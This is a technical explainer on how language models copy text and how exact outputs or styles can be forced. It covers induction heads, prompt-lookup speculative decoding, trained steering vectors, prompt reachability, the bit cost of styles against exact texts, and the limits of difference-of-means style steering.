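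Veitsman and colleagues think that training on natural text strengthens induction heads more than anti-induction heads because induction heads help predict the next word more often. Their ablations support the idea that forward and backward copying use different heads. Disabling induction heads ruined forward copying and hardly affected backward copying, and disabling anti-induction heads did the reverse.

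The bias can affect practical tasks such as listing code changes, which programmers sometimes need in the order they appear in a log and sometimes in reverse. Llama 3 models reproduced such lists almost perfectly in the original order but less accurately in reverse.

Fine-tuning largely removed the bias that a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights had acquired in pretraining. Veitsman and colleagues trained the model on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. It copied strings without repeated tokens perfectly in both directions, but still made mistakes in both directions when tokens repeated. The researchers fine-tuned only this model, and larger models train on much longer contexts, so it is uncertain at what length larger models would have the same difficulty.

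### Using the context to write faster

In *speculative decoding*, software guesses the next tokens, for example ten of them, and the model checks them all in a single pass instead of computing them one by one. This works because the model can predict what should follow every token of an existing text at once. The guesses usually come from a smaller model, but when the output is likely to repeat the context, software can copy them from it.

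*Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) describes a simple version called *prompt lookup*. The software takes the last three tokens, finds an earlier place where they occur, and proposes the tokens that followed them there. If it finds no match, it tries the last two tokens, then the last one. The model checks the proposal and keeps the part that matches its own greedy choices. If the context contains the ferry notice and the model has written "The ferry leaves", the software might propose "Oban at nine." If the model's own choice is "Mull", it rejects the whole proposal and writes "Mull".

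A match in the wrong place therefore slows generation somewhat but doesn't reduce accuracy. This is the main difference from an induction head, where a wrong match can change the output. *Speculative Decoding and Beyond* (2025) credits *LLMA* as the first method to exploit overlap with reference texts in this way, and *LLMA* also leaves the output unchanged.

The repeated text can also come from the model's own earlier output. *AdaPLD* (2026) searches both that output and the prompt, since a long chain of reasoning often reuses phrases. *CoPyro* (2026) passes the copied proposal to a small drafting model, which can revise it before the main model checks it.

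In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, LLMA raised the average speed from 59 to 282 tokens per second, and a similar method called CopySpec reached 192. Both left the exact-match score at 51.9%, because they reproduce whatever the model would have written, including its mistakes. CopyGen averaged 901 tokens per second because it can accept long stretches at once, though much of that average comes from random keys. On code, CopyGen ran at only 91 tokens per second, slightly slower than LLMA.

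The guarantee of identical output applies to greedy decoding. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a related method, which also accepts only the model's top choice, does not exactly reproduce ordinary sampling. The method's output is more predictable.

### Letting a program do the copying

Veitsman and colleagues suggest giving models a copy-and-paste tool, much as developers give them calculators. The model would specify where a passage begins and ends, and an ordinary program would copy the characters. This prevents drift, however long the passage is. The tool suits keys, commit identifiers, DNA sequences and long lists of numbers, where one wrong character can make the result useless and the model can't rely on meaning. In the Python-list task, a short program could split the readings at the commas if it had access to the original input.

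The tool doesn't decide what to copy. Zhang and colleagues tested a crude rule that finds the longest match with the original and copies what follows, without having the model check it. The rule scored 92.9% on code, higher than both the original models and those with CopyGen, but 12.4% on scientific papers and zero on contracts and random keys. They say such rules do poorly because they can't determine where the requested passage starts and stops.

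Copying can also fail because of formatting. A clause with quotation marks or line breaks needs extra characters to be valid inside a JSON object, so a literal copy would be wrong. For this reason, another rule in the benchmark, which allowed only continuations found in the original, scored zero on contracts. A program that copies the clause and then converts it to JSON would add those characters correctly.

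A model that uses such a tool still has to identify the passage, for example by line numbers or by its first and last words. If the opening words occur twice, they are ambiguous for the program, just as they are for an attention head, but the program can detect the second match and request a longer opening instead of picking one of the matches.

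## Can a model be made to produce one exact text?

Suppose the ferry notice isn't in the context, so the model has nothing to copy, and someone wants the model to write the notice word for word without changing the model's weights.

The easy solution is *forced decoding*, the picking rule that permits only the target's next token at each step. It works even on a model with random weights, so the output doesn't show what the model would otherwise have produced. *Forcing* the model itself is harder, and means finding an input, or a change to the activations, that makes the model assign the highest probability to each token of the target in turn.

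Feeding a model the right tokens is still useful for measurement. In *teacher forcing*, researchers supply the target one token at a time and record how the model ranks each correct next token. If the correct token ranks first at every position, greedy decoding will write the whole target, because each correct choice leads to the same context as in the test. A single error removes this guarantee. A model that ranks 12 of the ferry notice's 13 tokens first, missing only the opening "The", scores 92%, but when it generates the text itself, it might start with "Welcome" and never mention a ferry.

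### One vector for one sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for vectors that make GPT-2 write a chosen sentence. Averaging such vectors over many texts can give a direction for a sentiment or a style, but each original vector has one sentence as its target. The researchers used the version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights and found each vector as follows:

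1. Start with a vector z of 768 random numbers, the width of the model's residual stream.
2. Run the model on the target with teacher forcing, adding z to the activations at a chosen place.
3. Calculate how each number in z affects the probability of the target, and adjust them all slightly to raise it. Repeat many times.
4. Give the model only z and a start-of-text token, and let it write by greedy decoding.

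The quantity that step 3 maximises is:

Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1), z)

where x_t is the target's token at position t. The test set had 256 sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia, some of them over 100 words long. The table gives recovery in BLEU, a score based on shared runs of up to four tokens, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Injection point | z at every token | z at the first token only |
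|---|---|---|
| Embedding, before the first layer | 33.99 | – |
| Layer 6 of 12, after attention | 100.0 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the MLP | 100.0 | 99.25 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.72 |
| Output head | 6.72 | – |

Subramani's retrospective on this work, *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), counts a vector as an exact steering vector only if greedy decoding with it reproduces the sequence exactly. By that standard, a score of 99.25 includes a few failures.

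The output head is a poor place to steer from because adding a vector z there changes the logit of a token v from w_v · h to w_v · h + w_v · z, and the added term is the same at every position. The vector can therefore make "ferry" more likely throughout the notice, but it can't favour "ferry" in second place and "leaves" in third. If z is added in the middle of the model, later layers combine it with the tokens written so far, so one vector can have a different effect at each step.

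Inputs can still force a text, despite the low score at the embedding. When Subramani and colleagues placed a trained vector before the text, as if it were an extra token, recovery on the book sentences was 81.7 with one vector and 98.7 with ten. Adding a vector to the embeddings changes every token the model reads, whereas placing it in an extra position leaves the tokens intact and lets later positions attend to it.

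Smaller vectors recovered sentences less well, scoring 94 with 576 adjustable numbers, 83 with 384 and 43 with 192. The failures were mainly on longer sentences. Different values of z can recover the same sentence. For 63 of 64 book sentences, eight searches from different random starting points all found a vector that worked, and the average of the eight vectors scored 99.4.

### What random text tests

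A vector might store a sentence the way a compressed file does, with the model only unpacking it. Researchers test this with random tokens, so that all the information has to come from the vector.

Subramani describes the first such test, from 2019, on recurrent models, which carry a state of fixed size from one token to the next. The researchers added a trained vector to the state at every step. The largest model almost perfectly recovered natural sentences, as well as random sequences of up to 28 tokens. Natural text was much easier to recover than random sequences of similar length. In later tests on GPT-2, book sentences were also easiest to recover, followed by the same sentences with their words shuffled, then random tokens.

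Subramani and colleagues conclude that the vectors don't simply memorise their targets. This is right in the sense that the model can predict some of the words itself. In the ferry notice, for example, it can probably guess "at" after "leaves Oban", so the vector mainly has to supply the less predictable words. But the success on random tokens shows that a vector can also store an arbitrary sequence, and the advantage for natural text doesn't show that the vector represents what a sentence means. There is separate evidence that it does. The similarity between two sentences' vectors had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings of the sentences' similarity, twice the figure for a plain average of GPT-2's vectors.

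### How much text one vector can hold

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used much larger models and trained one input vector for each text, which they placed before the text. The table gives the longest texts, in tokens, that a single vector could hold with at least 99% of tokens correct.

| Model | Books | Random words |
|---|---|---|
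| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

The limits for fan fiction published after October 2024 were nearly the same as those for books, so recall of training text doesn't explain the results.

Whether a vector can hold a text depends on how surprising the text is to the model, not on how long it is. Surprise is measured in bits, as the sum of −log₂ p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector removed about 4,900 bits of surprise from book text and 4,500 from random words. A vector that can remove 4,800 bits would hold 1,600 tokens of a text that averages 3 bits per token, but only 800 tokens of one that averages 6.

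The size of the vector also sets an upper bound. If it has d numbers of b bits each, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the longest arbitrary text it can specify has length:

L ≤ d × b / log₂ V

For Llama-3.2-1B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can encode at most 1,931 tokens. In practice, the model reproduced 316 tokens of random words from one vector, about a sixth of that limit. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens.

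These results depend on teacher forcing. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that the last 1% of errors can ruin the output. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, vectors with a teacher-forced accuracy of 99.1% recovered only 0.4% of the text when the model wrote freely. The errors were almost always at the first or second token, so the rest of the text followed from a wrong start. At 1,568 tokens, an average accuracy of 99.96% led to an average recovery of only 40%, and recovery varied enormously between texts.

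Tarasov and colleagues therefore trained each vector on the first token until the model produced it correctly, then on the first two, and so on, starting each search from the previous solution. They stopped when they could no longer get every token right within a fixed number of attempts. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,438 tokens on average without error. Exact recovery therefore requires surprisingly little capacity, provided that the search requires every token to be correct.

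The average of 1,438 tokens is partly due to the limits of the search. Restricting the vector to a learned 256-dimensional slice of the space made the search easier and raised the average to 1,697. In SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller model, the same restriction raised it from 335 to 957. The search's limits also matter for the paper's conclusion that capacity rises steadily with the number of layers. Capacity did rise in Qwen3-8B, from 119 tokens with only the first layer to 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. But SmolLM2-1.7B held 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24, which may mean that the search failed more often in the full model.

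A vector that forces a model to produce a text doesn't work as a usable summary of that text. When Tarasov and colleagues placed such a vector before the original text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing the most plausible ending fell from 62% to 41%, even though the model could still read the text. In a test where models had to write their answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. Blocking attention to the trained vector in the first several layers restored accuracy on the plausible-ending test, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The early computation that produces the text also seems to disrupt other tasks.

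A model can produce a text from two trained vectors without reading its own output. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, obtained hundreds of correct tokens from a single pass. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) describes the input as one vector followed by many copies of the other, with the model predicting a different token at each position. The recovered texts were about half as long as those from ordinary token-by-token generation. The models produced only one correct token when given a single vector. An early mistake can't spread, because later predictions don't depend on earlier ones.

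### Which texts a prompt can produce

A trained vector can take values that no token has. Someone who can only type a prompt has far less freedom. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, calls the outputs that some permitted input can produce the *reachable set*. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied the idea to prompts. Given a fixed text x_0 and a limit of k tokens, the reachable set is:

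R_k(x_0) = all outputs y such that, for some prompt u of at most k tokens, the model continues u + x_0 with y

They assume greedy decoding and exclude the trivial case in which the controller writes the output itself, which is forced decoding.

There are too few short prompts to produce most longer texts. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 50,257¹⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens, but 50,257¹³ texts as long as the 13-token ferry notice. Each prompt gives one output, so these prompts can produce at most one in 10¹⁴ of the texts. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, so we can't tell from the count whether a short prompt could produce the notice. A longer prompt can quote the notice and ask for a copy, which works if the model copies accurately enough.

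Bhargava and colleagues proved a different kind of limit, for a single attention layer. The layer's output at each position mixes contributions from the prompt and from the fixed text. Take the output that the fixed text would give on its own, and let d_i be the length of the part that is perpendicular to the desired output at position i. The prompt has to cancel this part. The desired output is unreachable if, at any position,

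d_i > k × γ_i

where γ_i depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum length of the prompt's vectors. If d_i is 5 and γ_i is 0.4, for instance, no prompt of 12 tokens or fewer can work. The theorem can rule an output out but can't show that it is reachable. It also concerns the vectors that one layer produces, without the residual stream or the MLPs, so it doesn't directly limit what a whole model can write.

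Their experiments tested whole models, but only for a single output token. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed in front of a passage, would make a chosen token the most likely next one. In Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, this worked at least 97% of the time for the passage's real next token and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model had already ranked most likely. For tokens drawn evenly from the whole ranking, it worked 46% of the time in Falcon-7b. Some of the least likely tokens needed a prompt of only four tokens or fewer.

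These are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. They also can't be multiplied to estimate the chance of reaching a sentence, because the same prompt has to produce every token in it. Bhargava and colleagues left outputs of several tokens to future work.

The limits largely disappear if someone can choose a continuous vector for every input position. Jiang and Haghtalab (*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, 2025) proved that a GPT-style transformer with almost any setting of its weights can produce any output from some such input. They got GPT-2, released in 2019, to output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. A model's output is therefore weak evidence of what it memorised if someone was free to design the input. The proof doesn't apply when a model is given an ordinary prompt and writes token by token.

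*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) showed that steering and prompting also lead to different states inside the model. A context of limited length allows only a finite number of prompts, so prompts can produce only isolated points in the continuous space of activations. Adding a steering vector moves the activations off those points with probability one, whether the vector is random or a difference between average activations. Even a vector designed to match a prompt's activations at one token will not match them at the next.

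A prompt may still be able to produce the same text as a steering vector. The picking rule only requires the right token to score highest, and many different activations can give it the highest score. A vector and a prompt that quotes the ferry notice could both make a model write the notice.

### An exact sentence or any sentence with its meaning

Many more outputs count as a success if the model can choose its own wording. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) defines a meaning as a class of sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent. "The ferry leaves Oban at nine" and "The 9 a.m. boat departs from Oban" would belong to the same class. When the model samples its output, the probability that it expresses a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences in the class. If a prompt gives one wording a probability of one in a million, and 2,000 other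 wordings have the same probability each, the model expresses the meaning about 0.2% of the time.

Soatto and colleagues argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with a small probability. The strength of this claim depends on the classifier used to group sentences by meaning. If it sorted them only by topic, meanings would be very easy to reach. The argument is also theoretical and includes no prompt for reaching any particular meaning.

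Other researchers have measured reachability for coarser features. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, argue that engineers can govern a system they don't fully understand by measuring a few relevant quantities as it runs and correcting them. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, tested how well prompts control one such quantity, a formality score between 0 and 1. They divided the range into N bins and worked out how many sampled outputs are enough to find every bin that comes up with a probability of at least p, with a chance δ of missing one:

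m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

With ten bins and both p and δ at 5%, 104 samples are enough. For exact texts as long as the ferry notice, N would be about 10⁶¹, so the method can't map them.

Formality wasn't fully controllable either. Cheng and colleagues asked three models with 3 to 4 billion weights for stories at a given level of formality, and over five turns told them how far off they were. Without examples, none of the models could reach the whole range of formality from at least 90% of the conversation openings. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not.

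A model covers the range if each level of formality results from some request, even a request for a different level. Qwen3-4B came close to the requested levels, with a typical error of 0.09 after five examples and five turns. A larger Qwen model, with 14 billion weights, had an average error of about 0.25 with no examples and only one turn, not much better than the 0.33 expected from choosing a level at random.

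## Why is setting a style different from dictating the words?

Asking a model for a notice in the style of the ferry notice leaves the subject and almost every word open, while dictating the ferry notice itself fixes all of them. We can quantify this difference with information theory by measuring how far each request moves the model from what it would otherwise write.

### The cost in bits

Suppose that a model, given some prompt, writes each possible text y with probability P(y). Let S be the set of all texts in the desired style. Their total probability, P(S), is the chance that the output has the style without any guidance. The gentlest way to guarantee the style is to rule out every text outside S and keep the proportions among the rest:

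Q(y) = P(y) / P(S), for every y in S

If one formal letter was three times as likely as another, it still is. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far Q has moved from P, is the average of log₂(Q(y) / P(y)) over texts drawn from Q. Here the ratio is 1 / P(S) for every text, so the average is simply:

cost of a style = −log₂ P(S)

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that no other way of confining a model to S costs less. An exact text is the case in which S has only one member:

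cost of an exact text = −log₂ P(y)

Each bit halves the probability. The number of bits is also roughly the length of the message someone would need to identify the text with a code based on the model's probabilities. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Demand | Chance without guidance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A common style | 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits |
| A rarer style | 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits |
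| Two such rarer styles at once, if independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 bits |
| One new text of 100 tokens, at 3 bits per token | 1 in 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 300 bits |

A person who wanted the rarer style could have the model write about a thousand drafts and keep the one that fits, but nobody could get the exact text that way. If the exact text is in the rarer style, 10 of its 300 bits specify the style and the other 290 specify which text in that style it is. A request for the style alone lets the model choose which text to write.

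Each additional token makes a model less likely to produce an exact text. A style is often almost as likely to last through a long text as through a short one, because a formal first paragraph makes a formal second paragraph likely. Rhyme is an exception, since the model has to find a new rhyme every line or two.

If the 100-token text already appears somewhere in a context of 8,192 tokens, 26 bits are enough to identify it, because there are 2¹³ positions where it could start and at most 2¹³ where it could end. This is why verbatim repetition can be easy even though dictating new text is hard. Someone who pastes a text into a prompt has already supplied its 300 bits, so the request only has to indicate which text to repeat. A text that the model has memorised can also take few bits to specify, since its title may be enough to identify it.

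### Paying token by token

A picking rule enforces a demand one token at a time. If Z_t is the total probability of the tokens that the rule permits at step t, the cost of the whole text is:

cost = Σ_t −log₂ Z_t

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) calls this sum the "projection tax". It is small when the model already gives permitted tokens most of the probability, and large when it gives them little. Under forced decoding, only one token is permitted at each step, so the sum is exactly −log₂ P(y).

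Setting a style with a rule that can't look ahead may take more bits than the minimum. Suppose a model begins with "The" 90% of the time and "A" 10% of the time, and the style fits 1% of the texts that begin with "The" and half of those that begin with "A". P(S) is then 5.9%, and the minimum is 4.1 bits. To achieve that minimum, the model would have to start with "A" about 85% of the time. But a token-by-token rule doesn't forbid "The", because some texts that begin with it fit the style. The model therefore still starts with "The" 90% of the time, and the average is at least 6.1 bits.

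### What the count leaves out

The bit count doesn't show whether anyone can find a prompt or vector that makes the model produce a given text. The vectors that Kuratov and colleagues trained could hold far more than 300 bits, but they had to search for a new vector for each text.

It also leaves out copying errors, since a request can identify a passage perfectly and still get a faulty copy.

Finally, someone has to decide which texts belong to S. Two judges with different ideas of formality would calculate different values for the same request. A single judge would also get a different value after changing the prompt.

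### Averaging texts to find a direction

In *difference-of-means* steering, researchers subtract the average activations on texts without a trait from the average on texts with it, as in the earlier example of casual and formal texts. While the model writes, they multiply the resulting vector v by a strength λ and add it to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + λv

A simplified picture shows why this can work. Suppose that the activations for each text are the sum of a style part s and a content part c. With bars for averages, the difference is:

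v = (s̄_with − s̄_without) + (c̄_with − c̄_without)

If both collections cover the same subjects in the same proportions, the content parts nearly cancel and the style remains. Averaging discards the details specific to each text, but a vector that reproduces a single sentence has to keep them.

The first vectors of this kind were averages of such one-sentence vectors. In Subramani's example from Yelp restaurant reviews, the researchers started from the vector for one review and added a multiple of the difference between negative and positive reviews. At strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, the model still wrote "the taste is excellent!" At 1.5, it wrote "the taste is bitter and bitter" and kept repeating itself. In the other direction, the model still wrote "the desserts were very bland" at 0.5 and 1.0, but at 1.5 it wrote "the desserts were very tasty".

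Greedy decoding can explain the sudden change. Suppose that "excellent" leads "bitter" by 3 logits and that each unit of strength shifts the difference by 2.5 logits towards "bitter". At a strength of 1.0, "excellent" still leads by half a logit, so the output is unchanged. At 1.5, "bitter" leads. The shift still applies after the model writes "bitter", which probably helps to cause the repetition.

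Sentiment is also a doubtful example of style, because calling a dessert "tasty" instead of "bland" changes the meaning as well as the wording.

### Style vectors on open and factual questions

In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (2024), Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues extended the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open model that follows instructions. They took the average for the target style and subtracted the average for all the other styles in the same dataset, so they didn't need to know the style of the unsteered output. The datasets covered sentiment, six emotions, and Shakespearean versus modern English.

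The study compared two ways of getting the vectors. One searched for a separate vector that made the model reproduce each sentence, then averaged those vectors. This took 150 hours for the Yelp reviews and yielded 470 usable vectors. The other recorded activations while the model read the texts, which took at most eight hours per dataset. The recorded activations also steered the model more strongly, and later work has mostly used them.

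Konen and colleagues tested steering on 50 factual prompts, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 that left room for opinion, such as "Describe a piece of artwork." Steering changed the sentiment and emotion of the answers to the opinion prompts but had little effect on the factual ones. This may be because few of the answers a model is likely to give about who painted the Mona Lisa are joyful, so a joyful style has a much smaller P(S) there than on an opinion prompt and takes more bits to specify.

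Steering the model towards Shakespeare's style gave a definition of happiness "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow". The language became archaic while the topic stayed the same, so this is better evidence about style than the sentiment results, though it is only one example. When the push towards sadness was too strong, the model described an elderly woman as "sadly sadly sadly". The strength at which this happened varied with the prompt and the style.

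A plain instruction to answer in a positive manner had little effect on Alpaca, but newer models respond much better. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026), a short instruction raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for expressing requested emotions from 16.5 to 74.3 out of 100, while ordinary difference-of-means steering reached 58.6. In Gemma-2-9B, steering scored slightly higher than the instruction, at 78.9 against 76.7. A steering vector still has the advantage that its strength is a number someone can raise gradually.

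### What human readers noticed

Until January 2026, researchers had mostly used automatic classifiers to judge steered emotion. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. Each participant read answers to one of 19 prompts, steered towards six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. They rated the emotions and comprehensibility of each answer from 0 to 7. The table gives the average rating for the target emotion.

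| Target emotion | No steering | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Five of the six emotions became stronger. Joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then fell. Most texts remained easy to understand up to a strength of about 0.15. Above that, they became harder to understand, with the steepest decline for disgust and surprise. These strengths apply only to this set-up, in which the researchers added vectors at every layer, whereas Konen and colleagues had used three layers.

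The vectors were not very selective. Readers also noticed more disgust and sadness in the texts steered towards anger. At the highest steering strength, the classifier scored these texts only about 0.2 for anger but over 0.5 for disgust. The vector may mix the emotions, or angry writing may naturally express disgust as well.

Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said rather than what is said, and compare it to a filter that leaves the facts unchanged. Their participants rated emotion and comprehensibility, but not whether the facts had stayed the same. The study is strong evidence that people notice the steering, but it doesn't test whether the steering changes only the style.

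### Thirty-six preferences

Most styles people ask for are not emotions. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (July 2026), Subbiah, Hall and McKeown tested 36 preferences, from bullet points to the manner of an old radio broadcast, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each preference, the models answered general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, under instructions either to show the trait or to avoid it. The steering vector was the difference in average activations between the two sets of answers. The researchers then tuned each vector's layer and strength to express the trait as strongly as possible while keeping the text coherent.

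Six traits were among the ten most effective in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Six others were among the ten least effective in both: rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style, question-and-answer structure, third-person perspective and conditional expressions.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering vectors work best for traits that affect the whole text and resemble what models often write anyway. Rhyme, by contrast, matters mainly at the ends of lines. Their suggestion fits the method, which adds the same vector at every token, but it doesn't fit all the results. Vectors work well for capitals used for emphasis, which affect only a few words, and badly for a third-person perspective, which affects the whole text.

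Many vectors also lost strength when the researchers, who had tuned them on short questions, used them to write emails and summaries. The losses were greater for summaries, which are usually impersonal. Tweet style, however, became much stronger. Part of the difference between tasks could come from the scoring, because one model judged the short answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and another judged the emails and summaries on a scale from −2 to 2.

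Combining vectors was even harder. The table shows the results of applying two at once. The change is the difference in average trait expression compared with using each vector alone, and both measures use a 100-point scale.

| Method | Qwen, change | Qwen, coherence | Llama, change | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
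| Average the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average vectors of equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the requested traits at all. Averaging vectors of equal length kept the text coherent, partly because averaging weakens the push. In an average of n vectors, each trait gets 1/n of the push it would get alone, and if the vectors are perpendicular, the total push is 1/√n of a single vector's. Going from two traits to four therefore halves the push for each trait and weakens the total by 29%. Subbiah and colleagues note that the strength probably needs to rise with the number of traits.

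Specifying four independent styles, each found in one text in a thousand, would take about 40 bits, far fewer than specifying one exact sentence of ordinary length. A model can fail to show all four styles at once even though plenty of suitable texts exist, because adding the style vectors, which are averages, doesn't necessarily give a direction that leads to those texts. Searching for a vector that maximises all four traits might succeed where adding ready-made vectors failed, but Subbiah and colleagues compared only ways of combining existing vectors.

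Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, partly explains why some vectors work better than others. A difference of means is the average of many differences, one for each pair of examples. Braun measured how closely these differences aligned in direction, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The more closely they aligned, the more reliably their average steered Llama-2-7B. When they point in different directions, the average may represent none of them well, and a vector that helps overall can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some questions. Braun didn't test writing styles, but the same measurement would be easy to make for rhyme and bullet points.

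### When a style direction carries content

The content parts of the two averages often don't cancel. For example, Konen and colleagues asked Alpaca about a typical family's day in 1980 and steered the answer with the positive vector from the Yelp reviews. In Alpaca's answer, the family had "great food", a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and varied dinners.

Both the positive and the negative reviews were about restaurants, so the topic of food should have mostly cancelled out. Perhaps satisfied customers write more about the food, or perhaps the praise in this dataset is mostly words for good food. If the second explanation is right, balancing the topics would not have solved the problem, because the dataset contains hardly any praise of other things.

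*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports a similar failure in diffusion language models, which fill in a text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The researchers first learned a formal style from news articles and government proceedings. When they used that style to make film reviews more formal, the model LLaDA repeated "president of the Senate". They then learned the style from film reviews instead.

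Steering a model's style can even change the language it writes in. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) describes steering a model between formal and informal writing in nine languages. About 10% of the outputs switched to another language, nearly always English, and switches were more common when the push was towards informal writing. The paper attributes the switches to the model's concept of informality being mostly English. The 10% is an average over six steering strengths, including zero, so the rate under a strong informal push must have been higher.

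These examples show that content leaks into style vectors, but not how much damage it does. Xenos and colleagues measured the damage by deliberately skewing the topics in the training data. For each of ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, they built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mixture of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. They then computed each vector by subtracting the average for all concepts from the average for the target concept.

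With the skewed set, the vector's cosine similarity to the topic direction was 0.849, so about 72% of its squared length lay along the topic. Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the researchers subtracted the topic component, which they knew because they had planted it, the score rose to 0.583. This is good evidence that the planted topic caused the drop, although few real datasets are likely to be so lopsided.

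In practice, researchers don't have a list of the topics to subtract. Xenos and colleagues therefore propose a filter that compares the target texts with texts for other concepts and keeps only the directions in which the target texts vary more than the others. The filtered vector scored 0.543 on the skewed data without any topic labels. On the full AxBench benchmark, the filter beat six other steering methods, but a plain instruction in the prompt scored higher. AxBench mostly tests what a text is about, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better for style.

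Another precaution is to compare texts written for the same prompt, as Subbiah and colleagues did. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *SteerX* that such texts can still differ in ways that have little to do with a person's preferences. The person's text may contain stock phrases and other incidental material that a neutral version may not contain.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, instead tried to split a finished steering vector into parts. They compared answers to biomedical questions with answers to general instructions, then trained a small network to describe the individual differences as combinations of a few directions. The directions they kept had distinguishable effects on the output, which supports the view that a single difference of means contains several concepts. But they had used language models to select directions that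 represented distinct concepts, so this selection partly explains why the effects were distinguishable.

A style may also have no single direction. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) reports that two methods for imitating an author produced vectors that were almost perpendicular but similarly successful. Braun likewise found that different training prompts gave different vectors for the same behaviour, and that these vectors worked about equally well.

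A style vector that leaks content still doesn't dictate the text. If a positive tone takes 3 bits to specify and talk of food takes another 5, the total is only 8 bits, and the model can choose among an enormous number of cheerful texts about food. The leak does blur the distinction between style and content. The vector picks out a different set of texts from the one the user wanted, and the user may not notice until the subject changes.

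Some mixing of style and content may be unavoidable. When Konen and colleagues asked for a holiday anecdote, the positive version described a relaxing family trip to the beach, while in the negative version the narrator suffered racist abuse and a physical attack. A model that invents a story can make it gloomier by changing the events as well as the wording. To test whether steering leaves content unchanged, researchers need tasks with content fixed beforehand, such as rewriting a given text. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) note in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* that strong steering can distort the meaning even in these tasks.

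### Exact facts in a flexible style

Many practical tasks need both kinds of control in one text. A reply to a customer can be formal or sympathetic in many ways, but it has to give the order number exactly. Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization*, explain that a style vector applied to every token can also affect names, products and order numbers, which the model may then paraphrase or replace. They call this "semantic leakage".

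Their remedy is to have a program replace the customer's name, the product and the order number with labelled placeholders before steering. The model writes its reply using the placeholders, and the program then puts the original values back, so the model never has to copy "ORD-1234".

They tested this on 600 customer-support cases with six Llama models of 1 to 13 billion weights. The replies gave more of the facts correctly than with steering alone, but the improvement was small (a standardised difference of 0.225, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect), and the rate remained modest. One likely reason is that the program can restore an order number only if the reply contains its placeholder, and the steered model can leave the placeholder out.

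## Can a model take a style from examples without repeating them?

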